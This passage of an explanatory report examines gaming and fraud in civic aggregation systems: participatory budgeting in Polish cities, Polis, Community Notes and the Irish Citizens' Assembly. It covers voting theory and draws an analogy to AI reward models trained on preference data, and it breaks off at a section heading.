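# Strategic Behavior and Manipulation in Deployed Civic Aggregation Systems, and What They Predict for AI Preference Data

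## How civic votes, ratings and lotteries are aggregated, and what counts as gaming them

Cities, governments and online platforms often need to turn many people's votes, ratings or reports into a single public result, such as a list of parks to build, a summary of what residents agree on, a correction to attach to a misleading post, or a panel of citizens to advise a parliament. The procedure that does this is called an aggregation rule. People who care about the result sometimes try to manipulate it by voting insincerely, bringing in friends to vote or cheating outright, all of which is loosely called "gaming". Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models on human judgments face a similar problem, since they also combine the opinions of many people, most of whom they do not know. Four civic systems have been in use long enough to offer some evidence on this problem: participatory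 budgeting, Polis, Community Notes and citizens' assemblies.

### How the four systems work

In participatory budgeting, residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. The practice began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989. In most versions, according to Rey and Maly (2023) in *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, residents propose projects, the organisers draw up a shortlist with a cost for each project, residents vote, and the municipality later reports on progress. Boston residents may vote for up to five proposals, and the city funds those with the most votes up to a cap, according to the City of Boston's *Participatory Budgeting* (2026). For the vote of early 2026, residents submitted over 1,200 ideas for spending $2.2 million, according to the City's *Mayor Michelle Wu Announces Voting Stage of Participatory Budgeting Initiative*. Ballots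 vary by city. A Warsaw voter may approve up to 15 local and 10 citywide projects, while a Krakow voter gives three points, two points and one point to three different projects. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting*, found that the vast majority of cities fund projects in order of total votes, skipping any that cost more than the money left, until nothing else fits. Much of the data comes from Poland, where the law requires every major city to spend at least 0.5% of its budget this way.

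Polis is open-source software for finding out where a large group agrees and where it splits. Participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the software's makers, describes how it processes the votes. The software stores them in a grid with one row per participant, places people who vote alike near each other on a two-dimensional map, and divides the map into two to five opinion groups. For each statement, it estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees, then multiplies those chances together. With two groups, a statement scores 0.81 if agreement is 90% in both, but 0.09 if it is 90% in one and 10% in the other. Moderators can reject statements, which gives them real power over the outcome. In a 2015 consultation in Taiwan on whether and how to regulate Uber, close to 2,000 participants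 submitted nearly 200 statements. Moderators kept 98 of these, and the analysis covered the 1,238 participants who had cast at least seven votes.

Community Notes is a system on the social network X in which volunteers attach short corrections or added context to posts. Other volunteers choose which notes to rate, and rate each one as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful, so a simple majority is not enough. A rule that rewards items supported by people who usually disagree is called a bridging algorithm. The software infers who usually disagrees from past ratings. Meta's *Community Notes*, which explains the version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, gives an example in which Alex and Harshita found the same five football notes helpful and Maria found all five unhelpful. Maria probably sees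 football differently, so a later note that all three like has wider support than one that only Alex and Harshita like. By January 2025, contributors on X had written 1.85 million notes, of which only 7.9% held helpful status and 88.1% still needed more ratings, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

A citizens' assembly brings ordinary residents together to hear experts, deliberate and recommend a policy; France has held one on assisted dying. Organisers invite randomly chosen households, and the people who accept form the volunteer pool. This pool is never a fair sample, because some groups, such as people with less education, volunteer less often. Organisers therefore set quotas, such as four to six women on a panel of ten, and run a lottery that respects them. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*, by Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, points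 out that when groups volunteer at different rates, a representative panel requires giving volunteers from different groups different odds of selection.

### Preference data and reward models

Preference data are records of which AI answer people judged better, typically when a company showed them two answers to the same question. These people, who may be paid workers, volunteers or ordinary users, are the rater pool. The company uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Usually, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap, which is A's score minus B's. The formula is 1/(1 + e<sup>−gap</sup>), so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The company then trains its chatbot to give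 answers that score highly. The reward model is in effect an aggregation rule, because it combines the judgments of raters who disagree into one score for each answer, and it also scores answers to questions that no rater saw.

### Five kinds of gaming

**Strategic voting** means casting a ballot that differs from one's true preferences in order to get a better result. Any voter can do it alone. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give an example with three voters and three candidates. One voter backs a, another backs b, and the last prefers c to b and b to a. If the last voter votes honestly, all three candidates tie and an alphabetical tie-break elects a, the worst result for her. If she votes for b, b wins. Conitzer and Walsh call this "manipulation" as a neutral technical term. Voting rules generally do not forbid it, and a ban would be unenforceable because an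 insincere ballot looks exactly like a sincere one. For the same reason, researchers need separate information about voters' preferences to identify strategic votes. *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds (2025)* compares the party that people ranked first in a survey with the party they voted for or meant to vote for, and treats a mismatch as strategic. This method assumes that people have no reason to misreport their preferences in a survey with nothing at stake.

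**Mobilization** means organising real, eligible people to take part on one side. Clubs, schools, campaign groups and trade associations all do it, and the rules usually allow it. It tends to happen in the open, so it leaves many traces, such as leaflets, group messages, a jump in turnout from one neighbourhood or a run of similar ballots, but none of these proves misconduct.

People disagree about whether mobilization counts as gaming. Boston lets residents vote from the age of 11. Suppose a teacher there takes ninety pupils through the ballot and all ninety vote for a sports court beside the school. That could be the first civic act of ninety children with a real stake in their neighbourhood, or it could be one institution capturing a city fund in a vote that most residents ignored. The ballots and the count are the same under either description. The judgment depends largely on whether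 other groups had a comparable chance to organise, and on what the city later claims for the result. Even if turnout was lopsided, the city can accurately describe the winners as "the projects that most voters chose", but it may not be accurate to call them "what Boston wants". In the Taiwanese Uber consultation, the organisers invited both taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and bought Facebook advertising to widen the mix. If only Uber had invited people, the same drivers casting the same votes would have looked like a lobbying operation.

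**Brigading** is coordinated voting or rating by a group that targets particular items. The participants may be real people, but they come to push one item up or down, often because someone told them to. Platforms commonly prohibit it. X's rules, for example, forbid coordinated manipulation, and X may suspend the accounts involved. Brigading usually leaves a visible call to action, followed soon after by a burst of ratings. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), an investigation by the Tow Center at Columbia University, documents a case from March 2025 in which a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note under one of its own posts as not helpful. The note had gained helpful status about three hours after it was proposed, and it lost that status about twenty-four hours later. The reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.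 The timing suggests the appeal may have contributed, but notes also lose their status through ordinary disagreement, and the published account does not establish how many subscribers were contributors who could rate notes.

**Fake accounts and impersonation** violate the assumption that each vote comes from a different, consenting person. In a fake-account (Sybil) attack, one actor votes or rates through many accounts that pass as separate people. An impersonator votes in a real person's name without consent. A project's sponsor might do either, or pay a professional to do it. The rules almost always forbid both. For instance, the City of Boston's *Ideas in Action* requires voters to affirm that they are residents and will vote only once. The evidence is mostly technical, such as shared devices and network addresses or sign-ups seconds apart, so an investigator with server logs can often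 detect abuse that an outsider with only the votes would miss. A victim of impersonation may also discover that someone has already voted in her name. Some systems make fake accounts harder to use. Meta's *Community Notes* sets a minimum of ten ratings before a contributor's ratings count. Changing the voting rule offers only limited help. Conitzer and Walsh report that the rules under which nobody ever gains by voting twice are an even less attractive set than the rules immune to strategic voting.

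**False statements about oneself** matter wherever the rule treats people differently according to who they are. A non-resident may claim a local address, or a volunteer for a citizens' assembly may claim to belong to a group that is scarce among volunteers. Flanigan and colleagues describe a hypothetical climate assembly in which a volunteer who falsely claims to have little concern about the climate raises her chance of a seat from about 8% to 40%. Organisers expect truthful answers. They can check an age or an address against a document, but they can't check an opinion, so a lie about one may go undetected.

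Real incidents can combine several of these. For example, a sponsor who collects identity numbers from people outside the city and votes on their behalf is both impersonating them and lying about where they live.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem proves

Of the five kinds, strategic voting has the oldest and most complete theory. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed a standing conjecture that no significant voting system in which chance plays no role can rule it out. Mark Satterthwaite published the same result in 1975. The theorem applies to any rule that always picks exactly one winner from three or more alternatives, without using chance, when voters may hold any order of preference. Every such rule has at least one of these properties:

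- one fixed voter always gets her favourite, whatever the others do;
- some alternative can never win, however people vote;
- in at least one possible set of votes, some voter gets a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences.

Hardly anyone would accept a dictator or a candidate who cannot win, so the last property is what remains.

Dropping one of the conditions sometimes makes a rule immune to manipulation possible. With only two alternatives, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. The same is true of choosing the median voter's favourite when the options lie on a single line, such as levels of a tax, and everyone likes options less the further they are from a personal ideal. Adding chance helps less. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) shows that the only immune lotteries are mixtures of two unappealing types of rule, those under which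 only one person's vote has any effect and those under which only two alternatives can ever win. Drawing one ballot at random and choosing its top option is one such mixture.

None of the four civic systems fits the theorem exactly. Participatory budgeting selects a set of projects instead of one winner. Rey and Maly report a related theorem by Dominik Peters, which shows that no budgeting rule can both be immune to strategic voting and give even a weak guarantee that large enough groups receive projects they support. They also report that funding the most-approved projects is immune if all projects cost the same and voters simply want as many of their approved projects as possible, though unequal costs weaken this protection. A cap on the number of approvals also gives voters a reason to vote strategically, since a Boston resident who likes seven projects has to drop two and may sensibly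 drop the ones that look safe or hopeless. A single Community Note is either shown or not shown to the public, so any weakness there has to come from the algorithm's design and not from the first theorem.

The theorem also doesn't establish how often people vote strategically. It proves only that some possible set of votes creates an opportunity to do so, and that set might never occur. Conitzer and Walsh describe a later result on how common these opportunities are. For a very large class of voting rules, and under certain assumptions about how votes are distributed, a coalition much smaller than the square root of the number of voters almost never has an opportunity, while a much larger one almost always does. With 10,000 voters, the dividing line would be somewhere around 100. But people who have an opportunity may not take it. *The dynamics of strategic voting (2024)* summarises surveys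 of real elections, which found little strategic voting in some places, including part of India, and clear evidence of it in others, such as the 2008 primaries in the United States.

The theorem also does not measure how much harm strategic voting does. Rates of strategic voting were similar in the British general elections of 1997 and 2001, but it had more effect in 1997. Conitzer and Walsh concede that when voters abandon a candidate who has no chance, the result may be the same as a run-off would have produced. But they also describe worse cases, in which a widely liked candidate can lose because everyone expects her to lose, and nobody then learns how popular she was. They add that strategic voting gives well-informed voters more influence than those who do not follow the polls.

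Rules that all fail the theorem's test can still differ greatly in how much a voter can gain by voting insincerely. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, measure this gain by how many like-minded, honest neighbours a voter would have to bring to the polls to be sure of doing at least as well as with her best insincere ballot. Under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, she may need one fewer than the whole original electorate. Under the Borda count, where a ballot gives more points to higher-ranked candidates, she never needs more than the number of candidates minus two, however many people vote, so with four candidates two neighbours are enough. These are worst cases and don't show which tactic people choose, but they suggest that a rule that makes strategic voting less effective gives an organised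 group more reason to put its effort into turnout.

### Kinds of evidence, and a bias they share

Evidence about gaming comes from official inquiries, ballot data, rating records, simulated attacks, mathematical proofs and organisers' accounts. Some of it concerns manipulation that is possible, some concerns attempts, and a small part concerns attempts that succeeded. A proof or simulation can establish only that manipulation is possible. For example, Selvam and colleagues simulated accounts that could create a false appearance of broad agreement on Community Notes. The Shadow of Ezra appeal was an attempt. To call an attempt successful, one needs to know what the result would have been without it. An inquiry can sometimes find this out by removing fraudulent ballots and recounting, but strategic voting usually involves no fraudulent ballots to remove.

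Confirmed cases are also a lower bound on how much manipulation took place. Inquiries tend to begin with a complaint, reporters find the appeals that people post publicly, and a careful manipulator avoids both provoking complaints and posting in public. Organisers who praise their own process have little incentive to search hard. Counts of suspicious patterns can be too low or too high. For example, forty neighbours who want the same playground will produce forty similar ballots without coordinating. Simulations can estimate how many results attackers could have changed, but not how many they did change.

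## Fraud and rule-breaking established by official inquiries

In a few cases, the organisers of a civic process found a serious breach and reported it publicly. Two Polish cities, Elbląg and Kielce, have acknowledged that people voted in other residents' names in participatory budgeting. In Ireland, the national Citizens' Assembly removed seven members after learning that a recruiter had found them through friends and family instead of at random.

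### Votes cast in other residents' names

In November 2024 Elbląg, a city in northern Poland, annulled its entire participatory budgeting vote and started again. According to a letter from the mayor to a councillor (Urząd Miejski w Elblągu, 2024), one or more people had used other residents' personal data to fill in paper and electronic ballots and to sign parental consent forms for children's votes. The city referred the case to the police and prosecutors, and later reported further irregularities found during the count.

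The letter reports that 11,364 residents had voted when the voting system closed, and that staff had not yet entered another 1,728 paper ballots that had arrived in the last days. Neither figure is a count of forgeries. The mayor wrote that forgery on such a huge scale had never happened before in the city's participatory budget, but did not say how many forgeries there were or name a project that had benefited.

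The city could not remove the forged ballots and count the rest, because staff had typed the paper ballots into the same system that received the online votes, and afterwards nobody could separate the two. The system also checked whether each ballot was valid, so once it had closed, the city could not validate the remaining 1,728 ballots and reach a final result. The mayor's main argument was that a city has to spend public money lawfully, so annulling the whole vote was the only correct decision. Another argument for a rerun is that deleting a false vote does not restore the real vote that impersonation blocked. The list of suspected offences suggests this argument, since it includes the harm done to people who could not vote because someone had used their data.

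The mayor also thought that publishing the results would have discouraged residents more than annulling them. On 27 November, the date of the letter, the new vote was still under way and running smoothly, so the letter includes neither the new result nor any conclusion by the prosecutors. The city kept the scheme and has since invited residents to propose projects for 2027 in Urząd Miejski w Elblągu's *Zgłoś pomysł w ramach Budżetu Obywatelskiego na rok 2027*.

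Kielce, a city in southern Poland, had a similar problem some years earlier. Radio Kielce reported that residents had phoned the city to complain that they could not vote because someone had already voted in their name. The report does not include the year, but the promised results date, Monday 28 October, and the name of the deputy mayor, Danuta Papaj, point to 2019. The evidence is weaker than in Elbląg, consisting of Papaj's account of the calls and her statement that the national data protection office would examine the matter. Officials planned to count and verify the ballots over the weekend and announce the winners on schedule, rather than annul the vote as Elbląg did.

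The city promised to confirm each future vote with a code sent by text message. In the first vote with this check, it received about 15,000 votes, according to a later report by Radio Kielce, compared with more than 27,000 online votes in the year of the complaints. The difference is not a reliable measure of past fraud, because online voting had already fallen from more than 32,000 valid votes the year before the complaints, and an extra step puts off some honest voters as well as forgers. The code went to whatever number the voter entered on the form, so it confirmed that the voter had a phone, but not that the phone belonged to the resident named on the ballot. The check makes forging hundreds of votes much more work only if the city also limits how many votes one number can confirm.

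### Why Polish cities struggle to check who is voting

Polish law leaves each council to decide how to check voters. Wróblewski (2025), the head of Poland's data protection authority, told the national ombudsman's office that no legislation specifies how organisers should collect voters' data or protect it from misuse. In a letter to the interior minister, Wróblewski (2026) added that the law does not define how to identify a resident or how to prevent one person from voting several times.

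The courts have not settled the question either. According to Wróblewski's second letter, an administrative court in Rzeszów held in 2019 that a name and place of residence are enough to establish that a voter lives in the municipality and is voting for the first time. In December 2020, the Supreme Administrative Court treated requiring a phone number or PESEL, Poland's national identification number, as a restriction on residents' access to the vote. In 2021, a court in Gliwice saw more use in the PESEL than the Rzeszów court had, because several residents may share a name. A city that adopts a check like the one Kielce introduced therefore takes a legal risk.

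Even a compulsory PESEL would solve only part of the problem. If the city checks the number against a register, it can confirm that the resident exists and has not voted yet, but not that the resident is the person filling in the ballot. Schools, employers, sports clubs and some campaigners hold names, addresses and often identification numbers for hundreds of people, which is most of what an impersonator needs. Wróblewski points out that people who gather support for a project often collect voters' personal data themselves and do not always realise that they are legally responsible for protecting it.

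Stricter checks also exclude some people. Some foreigners living in Poland and some children born abroad to Polish parents have no PESEL, and cities that require the number often disregard their votes. Wróblewski adds that some residents don't vote because they fear losing control of their data. He recommends that the law require reliable electronic identification and allow audits of the vote, while keeping the data that cities collect to a minimum. He also reports support for keeping paper ballots alongside online ones so that people without internet access can take part.

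### How a recruiter bypassed the Irish lottery

In the Irish case, seven people who should not have been members of the Citizens' Assembly voted in it, but no votes were falsified. The Irish parliament set up the Assembly in 2016, with 99 citizens and a retired judge, Mary Laffoy, as chair. Its first topic was the Eighth Amendment, the constitutional ban on abortion, and it went on to discuss ageing, climate change, referendums and fixed-term parliaments. A market research company, RED C, recruited the members.

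The method was meant to leave as little as possible to anyone's choice. A statement by the Citizens' Assembly (2018) describes the steps. RED C drew small electoral districts at random from the census list, in proportion to population. In each district an interviewer picked a starting address at random, tried every nth house, and chose one person in the household at random. The interviewer also had to fill quotas for gender, age and social class. People could not apply to join, and interviewers could not recruit friends or relatives together. According to the Citizens' Assembly's note on methodology, the national targets included 48 men and 51 women, 28 members from Dublin, and ten members aged 18 to 24.

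The Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of Members* records that the Assembly replaced 53 members who dropped out, 20 of whom had never attended a meeting. RED C had to find 13 of the replacements over the Christmas period, after the November 2017 meeting and in time for the 13–14 January 2018 weekend on referendums. RTÉ's *Citizens' Assembly agreed with recruiters' pay rise* reports that the Assembly confirmed it had agreed to pay the recruiters more because the search was late and complex.

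One recruiter supplied seven of the thirteen. RED C's audit, quoted by Newstalk (2018), found that the recruiter had asked family and friends if they knew "people who fit the criteria" who might take part. The recruiter then completed the survey with those people by phone. Three of the seven lived in Cork, two in Dublin, and one each in Wexford and Louth.

The phrase about the criteria explains why the breach was hard to see. The seven may have matched the vacant places perfectly by age, gender and social class, in which case an official who compared the list of members with the census would have found nothing wrong. Quotas control only the characteristics they list, and the random choice of doors is supposed to make the members representative in other respects, such as religion, political interest or trust in government. People who know the same recruiter's friends may resemble each other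 in these respects.

RED C had a check designed for this. Its call centre phoned recruits to confirm their details, and the first item in *Validation Questions*, its script for the original recruitment in 2016, asks how the interviewer approached them. Two of the possible answers, that a friend or family member had recommended them and that the interviewer had telephoned, should have ended the call and triggered an immediate report to the office. All seven still took their seats, and the Assembly's final report does not make clear whether anyone made these calls to them or what they answered.

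The Assembly's secretariat discovered the breach only after the January meeting, when it checked a random selection of recruitments. It raised the matter with RED C, which audited its recruitment for the Assembly since 2016 and concluded that the breach was isolated. The Assembly published the audit on 21 February 2018 and dismissed the seven. RED C apologised and suspended the recruiter, who had passed earlier quality assessments, according to The Irish Times' *Seven Citizens' Assembly members not randomly recruited* (2018).

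Neither RED C nor the Assembly alleged that the recruiter wanted to influence a vote. The recruiter was more likely trying to save time, since seven places had to be filled quickly and knocking on doors in December is slow. The political scientist Matthew Wall, in *Missing Links*, sees the breach as a symptom of a system that relies on volunteers and offers them very little money. This is plausible, since members received only their expenses and their commitment had grown from 12 months to 18. But it does not fully explain the breach, because three other recruiters found the remaining six members over the same Christmas period and followed the rules.

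In the Citizens' Assembly's final report, *The Manner in which Referenda are Held & Fixed Term Parliaments* (2018), Laffoy suggested limiting service to six months and asked parliament to consider paying members, both of which would reduce the pressure on recruiters. Recent assemblies in the United Kingdom had paid £150 to £200 a weekend, but she noted that some people might come only for the money. She also wanted recruits to sign their questionnaires at the first face-to-face interview, and companies bidding for the contract to explain how they would verify their recruiters' work. Requiring a signature would have made this shortcut harder, since the recruiter never met the seven recruits at their doors.

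### What the seven votes could have changed

Only 87 members attended in January, not the 99 that newspapers reported, and 84 of them voted. The seven therefore made up about 8% of the voters. The ballot was secret, so the secretariat could not remove their papers and recount. Instead, the Assembly declared a result undetermined if the winning side had led by fewer than 14 votes.

The number 14 probably comes from the worst case, in which all seven voted with the winning side, and the seven people the recruiter would have chosen under the rules would all have voted with the losing side. Removing the first seven votes would shrink the lead by seven, and adding seven votes to the losing side would shrink it by another seven.

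The difference mattered for one question, on whether to allow early voting in the weeks before a referendum. The proposal passed with 45 votes, or 56%, which implies 35 or 36 against. It would still have passed, by 38 to 35 or 36, if seven supporters were removed, but it would have failed, by 38 to 42 or 43, if seven opponents replaced them. The Assembly used the stricter replacement test and withdrew the result.

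Three other results fell under the same test:

- 35 members (42.7%) wanted no more than two referendums on the same day, the most popular answer to that question;
- 44 members (52%) wanted a form of ranked voting for referendums with more than two options;
- 41 members (51%) opposed spreading the vote over several days.

The last of these is confusing because the Assembly's February statement had listed it as 51% in favour. The remaining recommendations were safe, as the closest had a margin of about 30 votes. This method covers only the ballots. The seven also spent a weekend in small-table discussions, and the members helped to draft the questions on the Sunday morning. A recount cannot remove whatever influence the seven had on the others. The Assembly did not repeat the meeting, according to The Journal's *Seven people who took part in the last Citizens' Assembly weren't recruited*, so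 those four questions were never answered.

### The dispute over a wider audit

The disclosure came three months before Ireland was due to vote on the Eighth Amendment, which the Assembly had already considered. That evening the Pro Life Campaign, which opposed repeal, demanded a full audit of all recruitment, according to the Irish Examiner's *Pro Life Campaign calls for full audit of Citizen's Assembly recruitment process* (2018). It then asked for the audit to be independent. Eamon Scanlon, a member of parliament, wanted to postpone the referendum during a review of all 18 months of recruitment, according to The Journal's *Dáil descends into row over Citizens' Assembly recruitment criticism*. Another member, Mattie McGrath, called the whole process a "stitch-up".

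Laffoy replied that the incident was isolated and had no effect on earlier topics. The Irish Examiner's *Citizens' Assembly chair rejects criticism of 8th report* (2018) quotes the health minister, Simon Harris, calling it "entirely disingenuous" to connect the error with the abortion referendum. He also wrongly told parliament that the error had affected a discussion on climate change. The January meeting was about referendums.

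Part of Laffoy's reply is very well supported. The seven cannot have affected the Assembly's report on abortion, because it was delivered in June 2017 and they attended only the January 2018 meeting. The assurance about whether other recruiters had taken the same shortcut earlier is weaker, because it depends on RED C's audit of its own work, and RED C had an obvious interest in finding that the damage was small. Laffoy considered the audit and accepted its conclusion, but it was reasonable for the campaigners to ask for someone else to check, even if their motive was to stop the referendum.

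Some indirect evidence suggests that the earlier recruitment was not badly skewed. Wall notes that the Assembly's vote on abortion was strikingly close to the referendum result, and closer than polls taken during the campaign. This is weak evidence, because a panel can match the public on one question and differ from it on others. Another campaign group, Save the 8th, objected that the Assembly's findings could have a margin of error of up to 10%. That is about right for any random sample of 99 people (0.98 divided by the square root of 99 is just under 0.1), so the objection would apply equally if every recruiter had followed the rules.

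### The member replaced in 2016

The Pro Life Campaign also recalled an incident from the Assembly's first weekend, in October 2016. RED C was supposed to exclude anyone who had campaigned on one of the topics, because campaign groups could make written submissions. It asked about this at recruitment and again in the follow-up call, but a man who had belonged to a pro-choice group still became a member. The Irish Times' *Citizens' Assembly member replaced over role with pro-choice group* reports that he told the organisers himself and the Assembly replaced him. Around the same time, Laffoy was investigating a Pro Life Campaign complaint that a member had posted pro-choice views on social media, according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens' assembly mired in abortion quagmire*. This was probably the same man, in which case it is hard to tell whether the complaint or his own disclosure would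 have been enough to get him replaced.

There is no sign that he lied to get in. Newstalk's *Former pro-choice activist removed from Citizens' Assembly* (2016) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding during screening. The question in RED C's script is whether people are, have been or intend to be "acting in an advocacy role" for a group that is currently campaigning. That wording is easy to misread, and someone who paid a membership fee years ago could honestly answer no.

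The Abortion Rights Campaign thought the rule itself was wrong. It said the man had not been active since 2012, and that excluding people who had once campaigned would leave an assembly of people satisfied with the status quo. The objection has some force, because if many citizens have campaigned on an issue, a panel without any of them is less representative, even though it looks more neutral. The Assembly accepted people who had expressed opinions on the topics if they had not advocated for a group, but the two are hard to tell apart on a subject as widely argued over as abortion.

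### How much goes unseen

These breaches were discovered in different ways. In Kielce, the victims complained. In 2016 the Irish member came forward, and in 2018 the secretariat found the problem through a deliberate check, though only after the seven had voted. The Elbląg letter contains no account of how the first forgeries were discovered.

Complaints reveal only some impersonation, because victims discover it only if they try to vote. If a forger votes in the names of 200 residents, one in ten of whom would otherwise have taken part, about twenty will find that someone has already voted in their names, and some of them will assume a technical fault and give up. A forger who knows the neighbourhood can also pick people who never vote. Children are also unlikely to try to vote, and if someone forges both a child's ballot and the parent's consent, the family may never hear of the vote.

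Random checks do not depend on the victims, but they are much better at finding large breaches than small ones. If the Irish secretariat had checked two of the thirteen new members at random, it would have had an 81% chance of picking at least one of the seven. If the recruiter had brought in only one acquaintance, the chance of picking that person would have been 15%. Shortcuts of that size may have happened several times in the 18 months without anyone noticing, or they may never have happened.

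The official records therefore can't show how common gaming is. Calculating a rate requires the number of ballots or recruits that were properly examined and the number found to be false, and neither Polish city has given these figures in its public explanations. Comparisons over time are also unreliable. In earlier years, Elbląg had reported only isolated cases of people voting with someone else's data. The jump in 2024 may mean that fraud increased, that one careless forger was easier to catch, or that staff looked harder. A city with no reported cases may have honest voters, or it may accept any name and address without checking. Investigators also look for broken rules, so they have no reason to record lawful campaigning, however much it changes the result.

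## Ballot and project data from participatory budgeting

Evidence about gaming within the rules of participatory budgeting comes mostly from the lists of winning projects and from ballots, which researchers have collected from several hundred elections. Voters can leave a project they like off their ballots, organisers can bring in supporters, and proposers can choose which ideas to submit and how much money to ask for.

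### How leaving out a project can pay

Researchers call the usual rule, which funds projects in order of votes and skips any that no longer fit, the greedy rule. Suppose the budget is 100 and residents vote on three projects:

| Project | Cost | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 48 |
| C | 40 | 30 |

The city funds A, has 40 left, skips B and funds C. Now suppose three voters approve both A and B but prefer B. If they leave A off their ballots, A falls to 47 approvals and B leads with 48. The city then funds B, skips A and funds C.

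The tactic takes some coordination and a good guess about the count. One voter acting alone would change nothing, and two would produce a tie. It can also backfire. If a fourth project, D, also cost 60 and had 49 approvals, dropping A would give the money to D, which the three voters might like least. Supporters of A can retaliate. If three people who approve both projects but prefer A drop B, B falls to 45 and A wins again. If everyone reasons this way, the count no longer shows how many residents would have been happy with either project. In the extreme form, single-project voting, people approve only their favourite.

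### The Method of Equal Shares and free-riding

Several cities have adopted a different rule, the Method of Equal Shares, which Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced in 2020. It works in four steps:

1. The city divides the budget equally among the people who voted.
2. It looks for projects whose supporters together have enough money left to pay for them, and funds the one with the most votes.
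3. The supporters of that project split its cost equally. Anyone who has less than an equal part left pays all she has, and the others cover the difference.
4. The city repeats steps 2 and 3 until no group of supporters can afford another project.

In step 2, a project's votes count for less once its supporters have run low on money. The exact measure is the project's cost divided by the largest payment any supporter would have to make, which equals the number of votes when every supporter can pay an equal share.

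Wieliczka, a town near Kraków, was the first to use the method, in a 2023 vote on spending a million złoty on green projects. Each voter had a share of about 313 złoty, according to the published count, *Wieliczka Zielony Milion 2023* (2023). A nature trail costing 100,000 złoty lost with 496 votes, while a "green corner" costing 8,300 złoty won with 101. With the same votes, the usual greedy rule would have funded the trail and not the corner. Many of the trail's supporters had also backed other winners, and paying for those projects reduced their combined share from about 157,000 złoty to 137,000 after the first four purchases, and eventually to less than the trail's price. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion* (Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method left far fewer voters without influence on the result than the greedy rule would have, though the team includes the method's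 inventors.

The trail's defeat suggests a way to game this rule. Voters pay only for projects they approve, so a voter can free-ride by leaving a popular project off her ballot if it will win without her, which saves her money. Suppose 100 people vote on a budget of 100, so that each controls 1. Half live in the north of the town and half in the south. Everyone approves a park that costs 60. Each half also approves its own playground, which costs 20, and 40 of the northerners approve a skate park, which also costs 20. If everyone votes honestly, each voter pays 0.60 for the park and has 0.40 left, exactly enough for each half to fund its playground.

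If the 40 skaters leave the park off their ballots, the park still has 60 votes, more than any other project, and its remaining supporters spend all their money on it. The skaters still have 40 between them, which pays for the northern playground and the skate park. They now get three projects they like instead of two, and the southerners lose their playground.

This is riskier than it looks, because if one more person dropped the park, the other 59 shares would not cover its cost and nobody would get it under the basic rule. In practice, a city would probably still fund the park as a side effect of spending leftover money. The basic rule used only 32% of the budget on average in the Polish votes that Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues re-ran with all projects in one citywide pool. Organisers can therefore raise everyone's share gradually until the money is nearly used up, as Wieliczka did,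 and a small increase would make the park affordable again.

Peters's theorem implies that any budgeting rule that is fair to large groups gives voters some incentive to vote strategically, but the ballots alone do not show how many people act on it.

### Why a short ballot does not prove strategy

Most published ballots are in Pabulib, an open library of participatory budgeting data that covered more than 650 elections, mainly in Poland, when Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues described it in 2023. Short ballots are easy to find there, but their meaning depends on the city's ballot form. In Wrocław and Zabrze, residents can vote for only one local and one citywide project, so every ballot is short. In Kleine Wereld, a part of Amsterdam, 426 voters in 2019 approved an average of about 12 out of 52 projects each. Voting for a single project cannot have been the norm there, although a minority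 may have done it.

Even when the ballot allows many choices, a resident may tick only one project because she likes only one, because she came to support a friend's project and didn't read the others, or because she is in a hurry. She is voting strategically only if she likes another project and leaves it out to help her favourite.

The Stanford Participatory Budgeting platform comes close to providing the extra information needed to tell these voters apart. Local governments, mostly American, have used it for more than 150 votes. In some votes, residents who had completed the official ballot could fill in a second one, in a different format, for research only. The second ballot did not affect the result, so nobody had a reason to vote strategically on it. Gelauff and Goel (2022) published data from 124 official ballots and 38 of these research ballots in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*.

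Their results show that the ballot format alone changes what people choose. In 17 votes, the same residents filled in an approval ballot, which limits the number of projects, and a "knapsack" ballot, which limits their total cost. In 16 of these votes, most residents whose choices differed in average cost between the two ballots chose more expensive projects on the approval ballot. This is probably because voters who chose a few expensive favourites on the knapsack ballot had only enough budget left for something cheap, not because they were voting strategically.

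Gelauff and Goel also used ranked ballots from 31 elections to work out which projects would have won if each voter had approved only her top one, two, three, four or five. They compared the resulting budgets on a scale where 1 means the money is divided in the same proportions. The budgets from one and five approvals had an average similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for three and five. All these shortened ballots are sincere, since each lists the voter's real favourites in order. The result may therefore change considerably if many people approve only one project, whatever their motives.

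The paired ballots could be used to test directly for strategy. If residents approve one project on the official ballot but rank five on the research ballot, lack of interest is probably not why they left the other four off the official ballot. This evidence would only be suggestive, because the research ballot may require or encourage a longer ranking. Gelauff and Goel left the question to future surveys that would ask voters whether they knew how the city counted votes and whether they took it into account.

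Some cities use ballots that rule out voting for a single project. Kraków's ballot requires voters to give points to three projects, so a school or club cannot have its supporters vote only for its own, but the incentive behind that tactic remains. In the first example, a supporter of B could give B three points and the remaining points to two projects with no chance of winning, which would hurt A as much as voting for B alone. If many people choose the same hopeless project, it might win. The tactic also becomes harder to detect, because every valid ballot lists three projects.

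Wrocław's ballot has the opposite effect because it limits each resident to one project. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues compared the projects on offer in Wrocław and Warsaw and concluded that a single vote typically discourages people from submitting small, cheap projects. The two cities also differ in other ways, but the explanation is plausible because a resident with one vote has little reason to use it on a small project such as a bench.

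### Experiments in which the true preferences are known

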